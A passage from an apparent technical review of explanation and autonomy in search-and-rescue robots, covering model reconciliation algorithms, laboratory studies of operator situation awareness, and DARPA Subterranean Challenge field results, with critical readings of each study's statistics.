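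When an operator asks "why not A?", the robot's job is easier because it has to compare C only with A, and it can answer "A is blocked." Sreedharan and colleagues point out that such answers can be shorter than a full explanation, but the person may need to ask again, in this case about B. If the link is intermittent, the second question might have to wait until the robot next returns, so it is safer to send the facts about A and B together.

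There may also be several explanations of the same minimal size. If debris blocks the near end of route A and gas fills the far end, either fact rules the route out, so the two explanations are equally good in theory, but rescuers would prefer one of them. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

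### Searching for the smallest set of corrections

The robot finds a minimally complete explanation by searching through possible versions of the operator's picture. It starts from O and makes one correction at a time, either adding a fact from R that O lacks or removing one that R contradicts. For each version, a planner finds an optimal plan and checks whether the robot's plan is equally good. The search tries all single corrections before any pairs, so the first set that works is the smallest.

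Four differences give 2^4 = 16 possible versions of the operator's picture. If the search starts with the fewest corrections, it checks one version with none, four with one and at most six with two, so it finds the answer within 11 checks. Chakraborti and colleagues add a shortcut that first tries corrections relevant to the robot's plan or to the plan the operator would currently expect. On the old map the operator expects A, so the search tries "A is blocked". The operator would then expect B, so the search adds "B is blocked" and succeeds. If it follows only relevant corrections, it checks three versions and never tries the staircase correction.

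Each additional difference doubles the number of versions. On one of the paper's test problems, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds, almost two hours, with ten. A damaged building can easily have more than ten. The slowest part of the search is checking that no better plan exists. On two delivery problems, replacing this check with quicker, weaker tests cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but the result had three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

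Faster computers offer limited help because the basic problem is hard. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, placed it in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is usually ranked above NP in difficulty. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, reported that most methods still relied on blind search. They translated the task into forms that existing planning software can handle. In one form, a "leader" proposes an explanation and a "follower" checks whether it is valid.

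If the plan is only a route through a building, each check is a quick shortest-path calculation. The check becomes much harder when the plan must also account for something that changes continuously, such as battery charge. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning for such mixed systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

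Rescue work gives little reason to insist on the best route, since an operator is unlikely to object to one that is a minute slower. If the condition allowed a margin of one minute, "A is blocked" would be enough to explain route C, because C would then be only a minute slower than B. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest such a margin as future work, to allow for people who plan less exactly than the robot does.

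### Clearing the way instead of explaining

*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes a rescue robot that finds the shortest path blocked. The robot can take another route and explain that the shortest one is blocked, or clear the obstacle and take the route the commander expects.

In the three-route example, suppose that clearing route A and driving along it would take 12 minutes in total. The operator would see the robot on the expected route and need no correction to the map, but the robot would take 6 minutes longer than on route C. The plan might still look wrong to an operator who timed the robot, because route A takes only 4 minutes according to the old map, and the operator would want the other 8 explained.

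Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two options in one formula. The robot chooses a plan π and corrections E so that π is the best plan in the operator's corrected picture and the following sum is as small as possible:

|E| + α × (cost(π, R) − best(R)).

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and α is how many corrections the robot should send to save a minute. Taking route C needs two corrections and wastes no time, so it scores 2. If clearing route A counts as what the operator expects, it needs no corrections and wastes 6 minutes, so it scores 6α. Clearing is therefore better only when α is below 1/3, meaning that avoiding one correction is worth more than three minutes of the robot's time.

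A compromise between the two is sometimes possible. Suppose the debris on route B is lighter, and clearing it and driving through would take 8 minutes in total. The robot could then report that A is blocked and take B, which scores 1 + 2α. This is the best option for any α between 1/4 and 1/2. The robot should clear A if α is lower, and take C and explain if α is higher.

On the maps in Chakraborti and colleagues' empirical study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 with one correction, and plans that needed no correction had an average cost of 16. These averages come from different mixes of maps, so they show the trade-off only roughly, but avoiding corrections raised the plan cost considerably.

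The paper on balancing suggests that a robot in a collapsed building might still prefer to take the route its operator expects, because it has little bandwidth for explanations. That seems wrong for most searches. "Route A is blocked" is no longer than a message giving a victim's position, so the robot can send it even during a brief contact. Clearing rubble for several minutes to follow the expected route delays every later find and may bring down more of the building. The operator also can't watch the robot while it is out of contact, and sees its route only once the link is back, when an explanation takes almost no effort to send.

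Sreedharan and colleagues use a broader formula that also counts the effort of understanding an explanation and any puzzlement that remains. In their rescue example, clearing the rubble is the best option if each piece of information communicated carries a penalty of 50. A penalty that high might suit a commander handling several emergencies at once. Someone has to choose these weights before the mission, and changing them can completely change the robot's behaviour.

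### When a later explanation undoes an earlier one

A minimally complete explanation leaves the operator's other errors in place. If the operator then learns another true fact, it can combine with one of those errors and make the same plan look wrong again.

Suppose the explosion in the three-route building also tore a hole in a wall, and the corridor behind the hole is blocked. The operator's map shows the wall intact and the corridor clear. The robot reports that routes A and B are blocked, so its choice of route C makes sense to the operator. Later it drives through the hole to search a storeroom just behind it, and explains this second plan by reporting the hole. The operator can now draw a 5-minute route through the hole and along the corridor, so route C looks like a mistake, although everything the robot reported was true.

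In the example from Chakraborti and colleagues' paper, a Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm, must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A person who expects the robot to drive off immediately needs to be told only that driving requires a tucked arm. If they later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot has left out a step unless they are also told that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

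A *minimally monotonic explanation* prevents this. It is the smallest set of corrections after which no further correction from R can make the plan look wrong. In the building with the hole, the robot would explain that A, B and the corridor behind the wall are all blocked. The corridor seems irrelevant to an operator who doesn't know about the hole, but including it keeps the explanation of route C valid if the operator later learns of the hole from the robot or a fire crew.

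Monotonic explanations are usually only a little longer than minimally complete ones, but they usually take much longer to compute. The search has to examine far more combinations, because the plan must remain the best one however many of the remaining corrections the operator receives. In eight test problems with ten differences each, monotonic explanations contained one to five corrections, compared with one to three for minimally complete ones. Finding them took between 5 minutes and just over an hour, while the search for minimally complete explanations, with the shortcut, took between 12 seconds and about 2 minutes. In four delivery problems the monotonic search was faster, since nearly all of the five differences mattered and it could stop early.

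A robot could avoid most of this work by rechecking its earlier plans whenever it sends a new correction. This would catch the hole if the robot reported it, but not if a fire crew did.

### When the robot has no record of what the operator believes

All these calculations start from O, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has a correct copy of it, though they acknowledge that in practice the robot would have to learn it. Kambhampati argues that in search and rescue the robot and the human may well start with the same map, so the robot can assume by default that the human believes what this map shows.

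That is reasonable at minute 3, when the link in the east wing fails, but becomes less so with every minute of silence. By minute 8 the operator has heard about the man in room 12, and a firefighter at a window might have told them about the corridor too. Little is lost if the robot repeats what the operator already knows. A false belief held by the operator does more harm when the robot has no record of it. For example, if someone has wrongly told the operator that route C is also blocked, the message "A and B are blocked" does not explain why the robot took C.

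Sreedharan and colleagues give methods for when the robot is uncertain about O, what the operator thinks. The robot marks each belief the operator may or may not hold as possible and gives it a probability. With k such beliefs, there are 2^k versions of what the operator may think. The book's rescue example has four such beliefs, so it has 16 versions. A *conformant explanation* must justify the plan in every version. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the versions in which it justifies the plan.

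Suppose the robot assigns a 10% probability to the operator believing that route C is blocked. Reporting that A and B are blocked then has a robustness of 0.9. Adding "C is clear" raises it to 1, so the conformant explanation needs three corrections instead of two. To check an explanation, the robot constructs only two versions of the operator's model, the one in which reaching the goal is easiest and the one in which it is hardest. A plan that is the best in the easiest version and still works in the hardest is the best in all of them. Here route C is blocked in the hardest version, so the plan fails there until the robot adds the third correction.

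A *conditional explanation* begins with a question. In one of the book's examples, the robot asks whether the human knows that a certain path has collapsed, and if the answer is yes, no explanation is needed. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer can save a lot of explaining, because a question like "Do you know that route A is blocked?" takes as long to read as the fact itself. The question also needs a reply, so a robot that expects only a few seconds of contact should prepare a conformant explanation on the way back.

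These methods cover only the doubts someone has thought to list. If the robot has no useful estimate of the person's model, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest assuming that the person has a simplified version of the robot's model, or learning from other users which explanations satisfy people. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), on robots that help people with everyday tasks, argues that it is unrealistic to expect users to supply their whole mental model. Its system uses a language model to infer the mismatch from the user's question. For example, an operator who asks why the robot went through room 8 shows that they think the corridor is open.

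Sometimes the robot's model needs correcting. From minute 8 the operator's goal was to find a man in room 12, while the robot was still searching eight rooms in order. Model reconciliation would treat the operator's goal as a difference to explain away, although the robot's task was outdated. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other, because neither is likely to start with a complete model. This design is better for rescue work, but the dialogue can't happen until the robot is back in contact.

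In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the state of the world instead of the recipient's beliefs. They study shift changes, where one worker hands an unfinished task to the next. The next worker may not have been chosen yet, has unknown prior knowledge and cannot answer questions before the report is due, so any model of their beliefs is a guess that nobody can check. The proposed estimate uses the two available sources, the system's log and the outgoing worker's notes.

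The software turns the log and the notes into short facts, such as who is in which room, and records whether one or both sources support each fact. It keeps contradictions visible and removes facts that later events have made out of date. The evaluation scores each fact by how much searching it would save the reader. On 13 half-finished tasks from a game set on something like a hospital floor, reports that combined both sources preserved more useful information, by this measure, than either source alone. They also contained much less misinformation than reports from a language model given the same material directly. Nobody used these reports to continue a task, so the benefit to the reader is an estimate.

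The method suits the operator's situation at minute 18. A relief operator who has just arrived needs both the robot's log, which covers the blocked corridor, and the operator's notes, which cover the missing man. The robot has no model of the relief operator.

### Justifying a route and reporting findings

The theory's other weakness, which a perfect copy of O would not fix, is that its explanations can omit information rescuers need. In the three-route example, the minimally complete explanation reports A and B but correctly, by the algorithm's rules, leaves out the collapsed staircase because it has nothing to do with the robot's choice of route C. A monotonic explanation omits it for the same reason. A rescue team heading to the upper floor would discover the collapse when it got there.

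Even a victim can be irrelevant in this sense. The robot's tour of the east wing would have been an equally good plan if nobody had been in room 10, so an explanation could fully satisfy the formal condition without mentioning the person under the table.

Changing the weights does not solve this. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the search can give some corrections a lower weight than others, which would let it choose a gas warning over a locked door when either would justify the plan. But as long as every weight is positive, the search never adds a correction that the plan does not need, so it still leaves out the staircase, however low its weight.

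A model patch would include the staircase, and it is clearly the right choice when there are only four changes. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that a patch with hundreds of changes may be too large to send over a weak link and may give the operator too much detail.

A more promising fix uses the model that the book sets aside, which describes the human's own goals and abilities. Kambhampati describes how a robot can use an estimate of this model to offer unrequested help. A rescue robot could check whether each change affects the plans that rescuers are likely to make. If a stretcher team would reach the upper floor in 3 minutes by the staircase and in 7 by another route, the collapse changes their best plan, so the robot should report it. It would not need to report the jammed fire door if nobody is going to enter that wing.

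The same test would reveal a problem with route C. A low tracked robot can drive under a fallen beam that a stretcher team cannot pass. "Route C is clear" is true in both R and O, which describes what the robot can do, so there is no difference to correct, even though the rescuers still need to know about the beam.

This repair depends on estimating what rescuers intend to do, and their intentions, like their beliefs, can change while the robot is out of contact. The robot should report victims, serious hazards and the rooms it failed to search regardless of that estimate, and whether or not they help to justify its plan. It can then give the corrections that explain its route, starting with those for behavior that a reader of the log would otherwise mistake for a fault.

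The robot's mistakes also carry over into its explanations. If it has mistaken a hanging plastic sheet for a wall, the explanation "route B is blocked" is false, even though it agrees with R and helps to justify route C. An operator who accepts it will send the stretcher team the long way round. Chakraborti and colleagues allow a person to dispute a correction and get the robot's model changed instead, but in their formalism a correction comes with no evidence. To dispute the claim about route B, the operator would need to know whether the robot pushed against the obstacle or only detected a surface from 3 metres away. Bishop and colleagues label every fact with its source, which would partly meet this need, but their current software leaves the labels out of the finished report.

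## Laboratory experiments with people and a remote robot

When the link to the east wing returns at minute 18, the operator may have to take the controls again, for example to steer the robot back to room 12. They last saw the inside of the building at minute 3. Psychologists were studying handovers like this in cockpits and control rooms before rescue robots existed. People who have left a job to a machine are slower to notice when something goes wrong and to fix it, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

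### Taking over from a machine that has failed

In the classic experiment, from 1995, participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the program failed, they took longer to decide for themselves. The delay was associated with low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. How much situation awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task.

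Researchers have suggested several causes. Attention drifts when there is little to do, and people come to trust a machine that has worked so far. They also take in information passively instead of looking for it, and the machine gives them different feedback than doing the job themselves would. An operator at a cordon is in a more extreme position than these people, because there is nothing to watch while the robot is out of contact.

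In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered worse from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argue that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails, much as a taller tree falls farther. The evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in which the degree of automation had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and of −0.34 with performance after people had to take over by hand. The harm was most likely when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information, as a robot does when it searches alone.

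Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, since they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. Wickens and colleagues reply that the two critics did not properly test the effect. For rescue robots specifically, Bartlett (2015), in *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue*, cites a study by Yanco in which more automation let operators pay more attention to the robot's video. But they paid less attention to where the robot was and which way it faced, and felt lost if they had to steer again.

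A NASA lecture on the subject suggests making the machine transparent, so that its operator can see what it is doing and why. The operator should then keep enough situation awareness to cope with a failure, without giving up the benefits of automation. But a robot cut off from its operator by a concrete lift shaft can provide this information only afterwards, in its report. Whether that is enough is an open question, and the rescue experiments below provide only indirect evidence.

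### A robot that carries on without orders

*Plan or not*, the experiment with the beeping robot and the spatial puzzles, had 19 student volunteers. Each spent 20 minutes with a simulated humanoid robot in an office building of 16 rooms and tried to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible. Some doors between neighbouring rooms would not open, but each room had another way in. Half the participants worked with a planning robot, which continued by itself after 10 seconds without an order. The others worked with a waiting robot, which had no plan and stood still until the participant chose an action. The experimenters also ran the planning robot three times with no human partner.

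Participants with the planning robot reported more rooms than those with the waiting robot, though the paper shows the room counts only in a chart. The waiting robot and its human partner did no better than the planning robot alone, even though only the human knew which doors might be blocked. An operator with good information may therefore add nothing if the robot has to wait for permission at every step.

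The comparison puts human control at a disadvantage, though, because the robot lost time waiting whenever a participant turned to a puzzle. A fairer comparison, as the paper acknowledges, would use a robot that could accept a goal such as "search these four rooms" and work through it alone. It is also less clear how much the human partner helped the planning robot. The three arrangements differed significantly when tested together (F(2,19) = 19.56, p < 0.001), but that test does not show which pairs differ, and the lone robot had only three runs.

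Participants with the planning robot also did better on the puzzles. The paper converts the attention each robot needed into its fan-out, the largest number of such robots that one person could handle at once. Fan-out was 2.30 for the planning robot and 1.66 for the waiting one, so one person could handle two planning robots but only one waiting robot. Fan-out is the reciprocal of the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, so the planning robot took about 43% and the waiting robot about 60%. An operator with two planning robots would have only 13% of their time left, or just under eight minutes an hour, for witnesses, radio calls and the incident commander.

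The number of times a participant let the 10 seconds pass rose during the run and fell near the end. People seem to have learned that the planning robot could manage without them, then stepped in again when time was running out. In a real rescue, the last minutes are a bad time for the operator to start using the controls again, because by then they know least about what the robot has been doing.

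*Plan or not* found no significant loss of situation awareness with the planning robot, and suggests that seeing the robot's proposed next action may have kept people informed. But the reported statistics, F(1,17) = 3.50 and p = 0.67, are inconsistent, because an F of that size corresponds to a p of about 0.08. If the F is right, the difference between the two groups was fairly close to significant in a very small sample, and it would be unwise to conclude that autonomy does not reduce awareness. The measure was also a questionnaire on how well participants thought they knew the robot's position and understood its actions, so it could miss people who had lost track of the robot without realising it.

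The questionnaire's "complacency" score has a similar weakness. Participants rated how comfortable and easy the teamwork felt, and the planning robot scored much higher. In research on automation, complacency usually means failing to check a machine that may be wrong. *Plan or not* could not measure this because its planning robot's only bad plans were to try blocked doors. The paper leaves inaccurate robots to future work.

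### When the partner outside cannot see

In Bartlett's study, people played both the robot and the operator. Twenty pairs searched a damaged office building in the video game Minecraft for 15 minutes. The inside partner, as the robot, moved through the building on a computer. The outside partner sat behind a divider in the same room, with no picture from inside the building and a map that left out some of the damage. The two could talk freely, and the outside partner marked what the inside partner found on the map.

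In ten pairs, only the outside partner had the map, and the inside partner acted only on explicit instructions, as if under remote control. In the other ten, the inside partner made the search plan, gave the outside partner a copy and acted on their own judgement. A pair earned points for each of the 18 rooms it marked correctly and for pressing a button on each of up to 20 coloured blocks that represented survivors. It lost points for pressing a button twice or pressing one on a hazard. Some survivors counted only during the first eight minutes.

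| Average per pair | Inside partner follows orders | Inside partner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 38) | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Rooms marked correctly (of 18) | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Outside partner's workload (0 to 20) | 9.75 | 5.88 |
| Words from the outside partner | 938 | 231 |
| Words from the inside partner | 828 | 657 |

The most reliable results are in the lower half of the table. When the inside partner decided, the pair used half as many words, and the outside partner's workload fell by about 40%. The evidence for the higher score is weaker, because the difference is significant (p = 0.020) only after a correction for five other characteristics of the pairs, four of which came from the same ten-question test of spatial ability. Without the correction, averages and spreads like these give a p of roughly 0.18. The difference in correctly marked rooms was not significant.

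Still, these figures give no evidence that giving up control left the outside partner with a worse map. Bartlett had expected the outside partner's situation awareness to fall, but the average rose, probably because the inside partner kept talking. A robot that stores its findings until it regains contact gives its operator no such commentary, so the result supports autonomy with a working voice link more than autonomy without one.

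Two smaller observations could help with reports. Bartlett counted "excuse" messages, which were about places where the building did not match the map. They made up 11% of all messages among the ten best pairs and 6% among the ten worst. Bartlett points out that success may explain the difference, because a pair that gets farther meets more obstacles to talk about. The second observation is that eleven outside partners numbered the rooms on their map without being told to, and they marked an average of 9.7 rooms correctly, against 5.4 for the rest. Careful people may simply be more likely to number rooms, but agreeing on numbers before a robot goes in takes a minute, and a report about "room 12" is unclear without them.

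### Explanations that people write and ask for

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies on their theory that a robot can justify its route by correcting the operator's map. In the first, 22 people played the robot. Each saw the true map of a damaged building, a planned route and a teammate's out-of-date map. They had to mark corrections on the teammate's map that would show the route was possible and the best available. Each person did this for 12 routes.

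The 12 people who received no other instruction mostly corrected every error in the map. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete, containing only the corrections needed to make the route look best. So people can produce the explanations that the algorithm searches for, but only when asked to be brief. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that full corrections were popular because the maps contained few differences and nobody was short of time.

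Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words. Some compared the route with particular alternatives or worked out what each would require. Others left out corrections that the teammate could infer from watching the robot succeed. For example, a teammate who has seen the robot drive through a corridor marked as blocked doesn't need to be told that it was clear. Leaving out such corrections suits a report at the end of a run, when the recorded path already shows which ways were open.

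In the second study, 27 people played the commander. On each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to decide whether it was the best one or just one that worked. They could ask for an explanation first. A right answer added 50 points, a wrong one subtracted 20, and an explanation subtracted 5. Skipping a map left the score unchanged. After an explanation, a large majority judged the route correctly. They also recognised cases in which the explanation showed only that the route was possible. At the end, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

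Some routes were explicable plans, which already looked best on the participant's old map and so should have needed no explanation. Participants still asked for one about a third of the time, even though the robot had accepted much less efficient routes to avoid explaining itself. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed the requests to cautious scoring and the effort of checking a route by eye.

The scoring probably explains most of the requests for explanations. If an explanation makes a person certain of the right answer, asking for it earns 45 points. Answering at once with probability p of being right earns an average of 50p − 20(1 − p), or 70p − 20, which is less than 45 whenever p is below about 0.93. Even someone who was 90% sure would therefore score more on average by asking. The instructions also included a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, though no such route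 appeared. A third is therefore a poor estimate of how often a real commander would ask, particularly one who must wait for the robot's next return to get an answer.

The estimate also rests on only 40 cases with explicable plans, and the paper's totals are hard to follow. The cases it reports add up to 447 (382 that needed explanations, 25 with compromise plans and the 40 with explicable plans), but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced at most 324.

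Differences between participants may matter more than the average. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked for an explanation almost every time a route looked odd and one that was more willing to risk not asking. A robot that always explained the same amount would tell some operators too much and others too little.

### Telling the operator before they ask

A robot can tell its operator why it changed its route without being asked, which is called pushing information, or the operator can pull the information by asking for it. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, explain why pushing should be easier on the operator. To pull information, the operator has to work out what they need, form a question, send it, watch for the reply and take it in. When the robot pushes information, the operator only has to watch for it and take it in, but risks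 being overloaded.

The experiment had 60 participants, mostly students, and used a Minecraft building based on an earlier version by Bartlett and a colleague. Each participant was the navigator for two 20-minute missions. They watched the robot's video, exchanged text messages with it and marked victims and structural damage on a paper map of the building before its collapse. A hidden researcher played the autonomous robot, a method known as Wizard of Oz. In each mission the robot left its planned route at four blockages and four new openings. The second mission added a collapsing wall and victims who died after ten minutes.

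Fifteen participants each worked with one of four policies. Under "always explain", the robot gave its reason whenever it left the plan. Under "explain if asked", it waited for a question. Under "never explain", it answered such questions with an apology. The fourth policy worked like "explain if asked", but the participant practised starting the conversation during training. Chiou and colleagues added it after a pilot in which most people did not ask the robot anything.

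The choice of policy had no significant overall effect on the share of victims that teams identified correctly (p = 0.728) or on the accuracy of their maps (p = 0.136). It also did not significantly change workload or trust. It did affect how many questions navigators asked. Those whose robot always explained asked the fewest, and those who had practised asking questions asked the most. The extra questions were mainly about the robot's position and progress and did not improve the map.

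The abstract nevertheless reports that a moderate level of explanations and a robot that sends information without being asked "best supported" performance and shared situation awareness, which the study measured by map accuracy. This claim rests partly on comparisons between pairs of policies. Teams whose robot always explained made more accurate maps than teams who had practised asking (p = 0.020), but not than teams whose robot never explained. Four policies make six pairs, so even if all the policies were equally good, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one pair passed the usual threshold of 0.05. The analysis did not correct for this.

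The rest of the support comes from regressions that relate the number of messages of each type to the results. The regressions explain 21% of the variation in victims identified and 15% of the variation in map accuracy.

| More of this message | Victims identified | Map accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot answers "why" questions | Better, then worse | Better, then worse |
| Robot pushes information | Worse, then better | Better, then worse (p = 0.051 for the turn) |
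| Navigator pushes information | Better | Dropped from the model |
| Robot asks for information | Better | Dropped from the model |
| Navigator asks for information | Dropped from the model | No clear relation (p = 0.147) |

The top row fits the claim that a moderate number of explanations is best. If the model used the raw counts, the best number was about one per mission, and two were hardly better than none. The second row, for victims identified, does not fit the paper's description of a moderate amount of pushed information as helpful, because the signs of the coefficients mean that a moderate amount went with the worst results.

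The findings have other limitations. The regressions treat each participant's two missions as independent, so they use 120 data points from 60 people. They also cannot establish causation, because a navigator who has lost track of the robot may both ask more and draw a worse map. The researchers counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations. They counted reasons that the robot gave without being asked, under "always explain", as pushed information. Teams under this policy therefore had fewer recorded explanations than those who had to ask, which is why the policy represented a "moderate" level of explanation.

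The groups differed in other ways too. The hidden researcher volunteered more information under "always explain" than under "never explain", and Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison less clear. Average Minecraft experience, on a scale from 0 to 7, was 3.3 in the group whose robot always explained and 5.7 in the group whose robot explained if asked.

Explanations may still be useful. The policies accounted for about 9% of the variation in map accuracy, more than the 6% that the researchers had planned their sample to detect, so a larger study might well find an effect. An operator without video needs a message saying that the way is blocked, but the participants had live video and, as Chiou and colleagues point out, a navigator who sees debris fill the screen doesn't need to be told.

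The pilot study is probably the most useful result for an operator waiting outside. Participants could ask the robot anything but mostly asked nothing, even while they watched it change course. An operator who reads only "nobody found" has even less to prompt a question, so it is safer for the robot to report how it searched without being asked.

### An experiment with the link cut

In all these studies, the operator watched a live picture, heard a partner talking or looked at a complete route on a map. Except for Bartlett's human searchers, the partners were machines that made few or no errors, so growing trust in them was reasonable. That trust becomes dangerous when a robot reports a room as empty while a person is lying behind the shelves. Bartlett cites experiments by Kaniarasu and colleagues that show how hard it is to match people's trust to a robot's ability. The match was closer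 when the robot gave feedback on its own performance, but too much feedback could lower people's trust while they still left the robot to act uncorrected.

With only a few changes, Chiou and colleagues' setup could test the east wing scenario. The hidden researcher would cut the video at minute 3 and restore it at minute 18. In between, the robot would scan one cluttered room from the doorway and miss a victim. Half the participants would then read "nobody found", and the other half would read "searched in part from the doorway, floor hidden by shelves". The researchers would measure whether participants sent the robot back, since ratings of trust or workload would not show this.

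Such a study would need more people in each group than these experiments had. If half the participants would send the robot back after the short entry and 80% after the fuller one, the experimenters would need about 39 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 15 per group, as in Chiou and colleagues' experiment, they would miss it more than half the time.

Students might question the report less often than trained searchers would, or more often. A trained searcher knows that a look from a doorway is not a full search and might ask about room 12 regardless of the report's wording. But a searcher who is also handling three other buildings might accept the entry without question. Since experienced rescuers are hard to recruit in such numbers, it would make sense to find the better wording with students first and then ask rescuers to act on the two versions of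 the report.

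## Competitions and field trials

Teams in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge had to expect to lose contact with their robots, whereas people in the laboratory studies stayed in contact throughout. The robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for hidden objects. In the final, held in September 2021 at the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, only one person per team could control the robots and see what they sent back.

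### Forty objects and forty-five reports

DARPA hid 40 objects for the hour-long deciding run. The kinds of object used in the contest included backpacks, helmets, ropes, drills, mobile phones and heated mannequins representing survivors. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) explains the scoring. The person at the base sent each find to DARPA's scoring computer as a type of object and a position measured from the entrance gate. A report earned one point if the type was right and the position was within 5 metres of the true one. Each team could send at most 45 reports.

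The limit discouraged false alarms without deducting points for them. To score all 40 points, a team had to get 40 of its 45 reports right, or 89%. In the earlier rounds, which allowed 40 reports for 20 objects, half would have been enough. If a robot's software were right about one candidate in five, a team that reported every candidate would use up its 45 reports for about 9 points and could score nothing for objects found afterwards. But a team with ten reports left in the last minute lost nothing by sending its ten most doubtful candidates, whereas in a rescue every false alarm takes a crew away from other work.

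The contest was also more forgiving than a rescue. The scoring computer showed at once whether a report had earned a point, so the person at the base could learn from a mistake. In a rescue, the operator at the cordon cannot find out so quickly whether the warm shape in room 10 is a person. The 5-metre margin is also wide for an office building, where an error of that size could put a victim in the next room or on the floor above.

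Robinson and colleagues include members of one of the strongest teams, led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their robots recognised objects in camera images with software that had not been trained on images of the competition tunnels, so it made many mistakes. A strict setting would have cut the false alarms but missed more objects, so the team chose a permissive one. The robots then produced more possible detections than one person could check. For the final, each robot tracked its detections by their position in space before sending anything, which greatly reduced the number that reached the base. The operator then compared the picture with the position on the map and sent the report only if the two agreed. Some newer systems use a language model for this kind of check. The CSIRO team tied for the top score and came second only on the tie-break, which was the time of the last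 detection.

### Five interventions in an hour

The University of Colorado's team, MARBLE, finished third with two wheeled and two four-legged robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes how each robot could explore without help, keep going when it lost contact with the base, and report its map and finds. The legged robots were to go in first and cover ground quickly. The wheeled robots followed, each carrying up to six radio relays that it could drop on the way. When a robot came back into range, the network reconnected quickly and could send some kinds of message ahead of others.

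The supervisor could give a robot a destination on the map or steer it with a joystick. Biggie and colleagues count five low-level interventions in the 60-minute final run, and the robots otherwise operated autonomously. If all four robots ran for the full hour, that is one intervention per 48 minutes of robot time.

This figure covers only driving and leaves out the supervisor's work on the robots' finds. MARBLE's software combined repeated sightings of an object into one position, using a weighted median so that a single stray measurement could not shift the result far. The supervisor then saw the object's picture, type, position and a confidence value, and could correct the type or position before sending the report. A supervisor who steers only five times in an hour still has to stay at the screen if every candidate needs checking.

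### Twelve missions with and without steering

The CSIRO team had some early evidence of how much the steering itself contributes. It came from four one-hour runs in caves at Chillagoe in Queensland, which the team staged after the official cave round was cancelled because of the pandemic. Direct steering took up less than 9 minutes in total, or 3.6% of the time. The teams of robots and operators correctly reported 16 of 44 objects. The robots detected 14 of these, and the operator identified the other two by studying the map. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the robots might manage without an operator's directions, and designed an experiment to test this.

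A field trial in Brisbane consisted of twelve 30-minute missions over three days at an outdoor test site with ramps, stairs, loose ground and narrow passages. Each day had a new course with 16 hidden objects, and two operators took turns. Each operator first ran a mission with full control of the robots, usually three, and then ran a second on the same course. In the second, the operator sent the robots to a common starting point, launched them and could not direct them again.

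For 70% of mission time, the robots worked under *directed autonomy*, in which they move and plan by themselves while a person sets or changes their goals. For example, the operator might mark part of the map as a priority, and the robots would bid for the resulting tasks so that the best-placed robot took each one. The operator steered robots by joystick for about 2 minutes per mission.

The robots found 90 of 96 objects (94%) with operator control and a reported 81 (84%) without it. The 81 seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after the half hour ended, which Robinson and colleagues say did not count. Without those two, the published results add up to 79. A robot had detected one of them, a rope, 31 seconds before time ran out, but the operator did not look at the picture until 43 seconds after the deadline.

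The gap is also very uneven. The two scores were equal in three of the six pairs of missions. In the other three, the robots found 16 objects with operator control against 13 without it, 15 against 14, and 14 against 7. That last pair accounts for 7 of the 11 objects separating the totals of 90 and 79. An added obstacle had left only a narrow opening on that course, and the unsupervised robots got stuck there, while an operator had steered the team past the same spot. The other operator's robots found 14 objects on the course alone. Three out of three differences would point the same way by chance one time in four, so the experiment gives weak evidence that control usually helps, and better evidence that it can save a mission that would otherwise go badly.

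The robots also covered more ground with control, 17,714 square metres over the six missions compared with 15,937 without it, a difference of 11%. They drove 14% farther. Robinson and colleagues give these differences as 10.56% and 12.71% because they divide by the average of the two conditions. Most pairs ended with roughly equal coverage, and the blocked course again made a large difference.

The most consistent advantage of control was an earlier first detection. The controlled robots made their first detection after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for those without control. They were first in all six pairs, though by only 3 or 4 seconds in two of them.

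### Earlier finds and later reports

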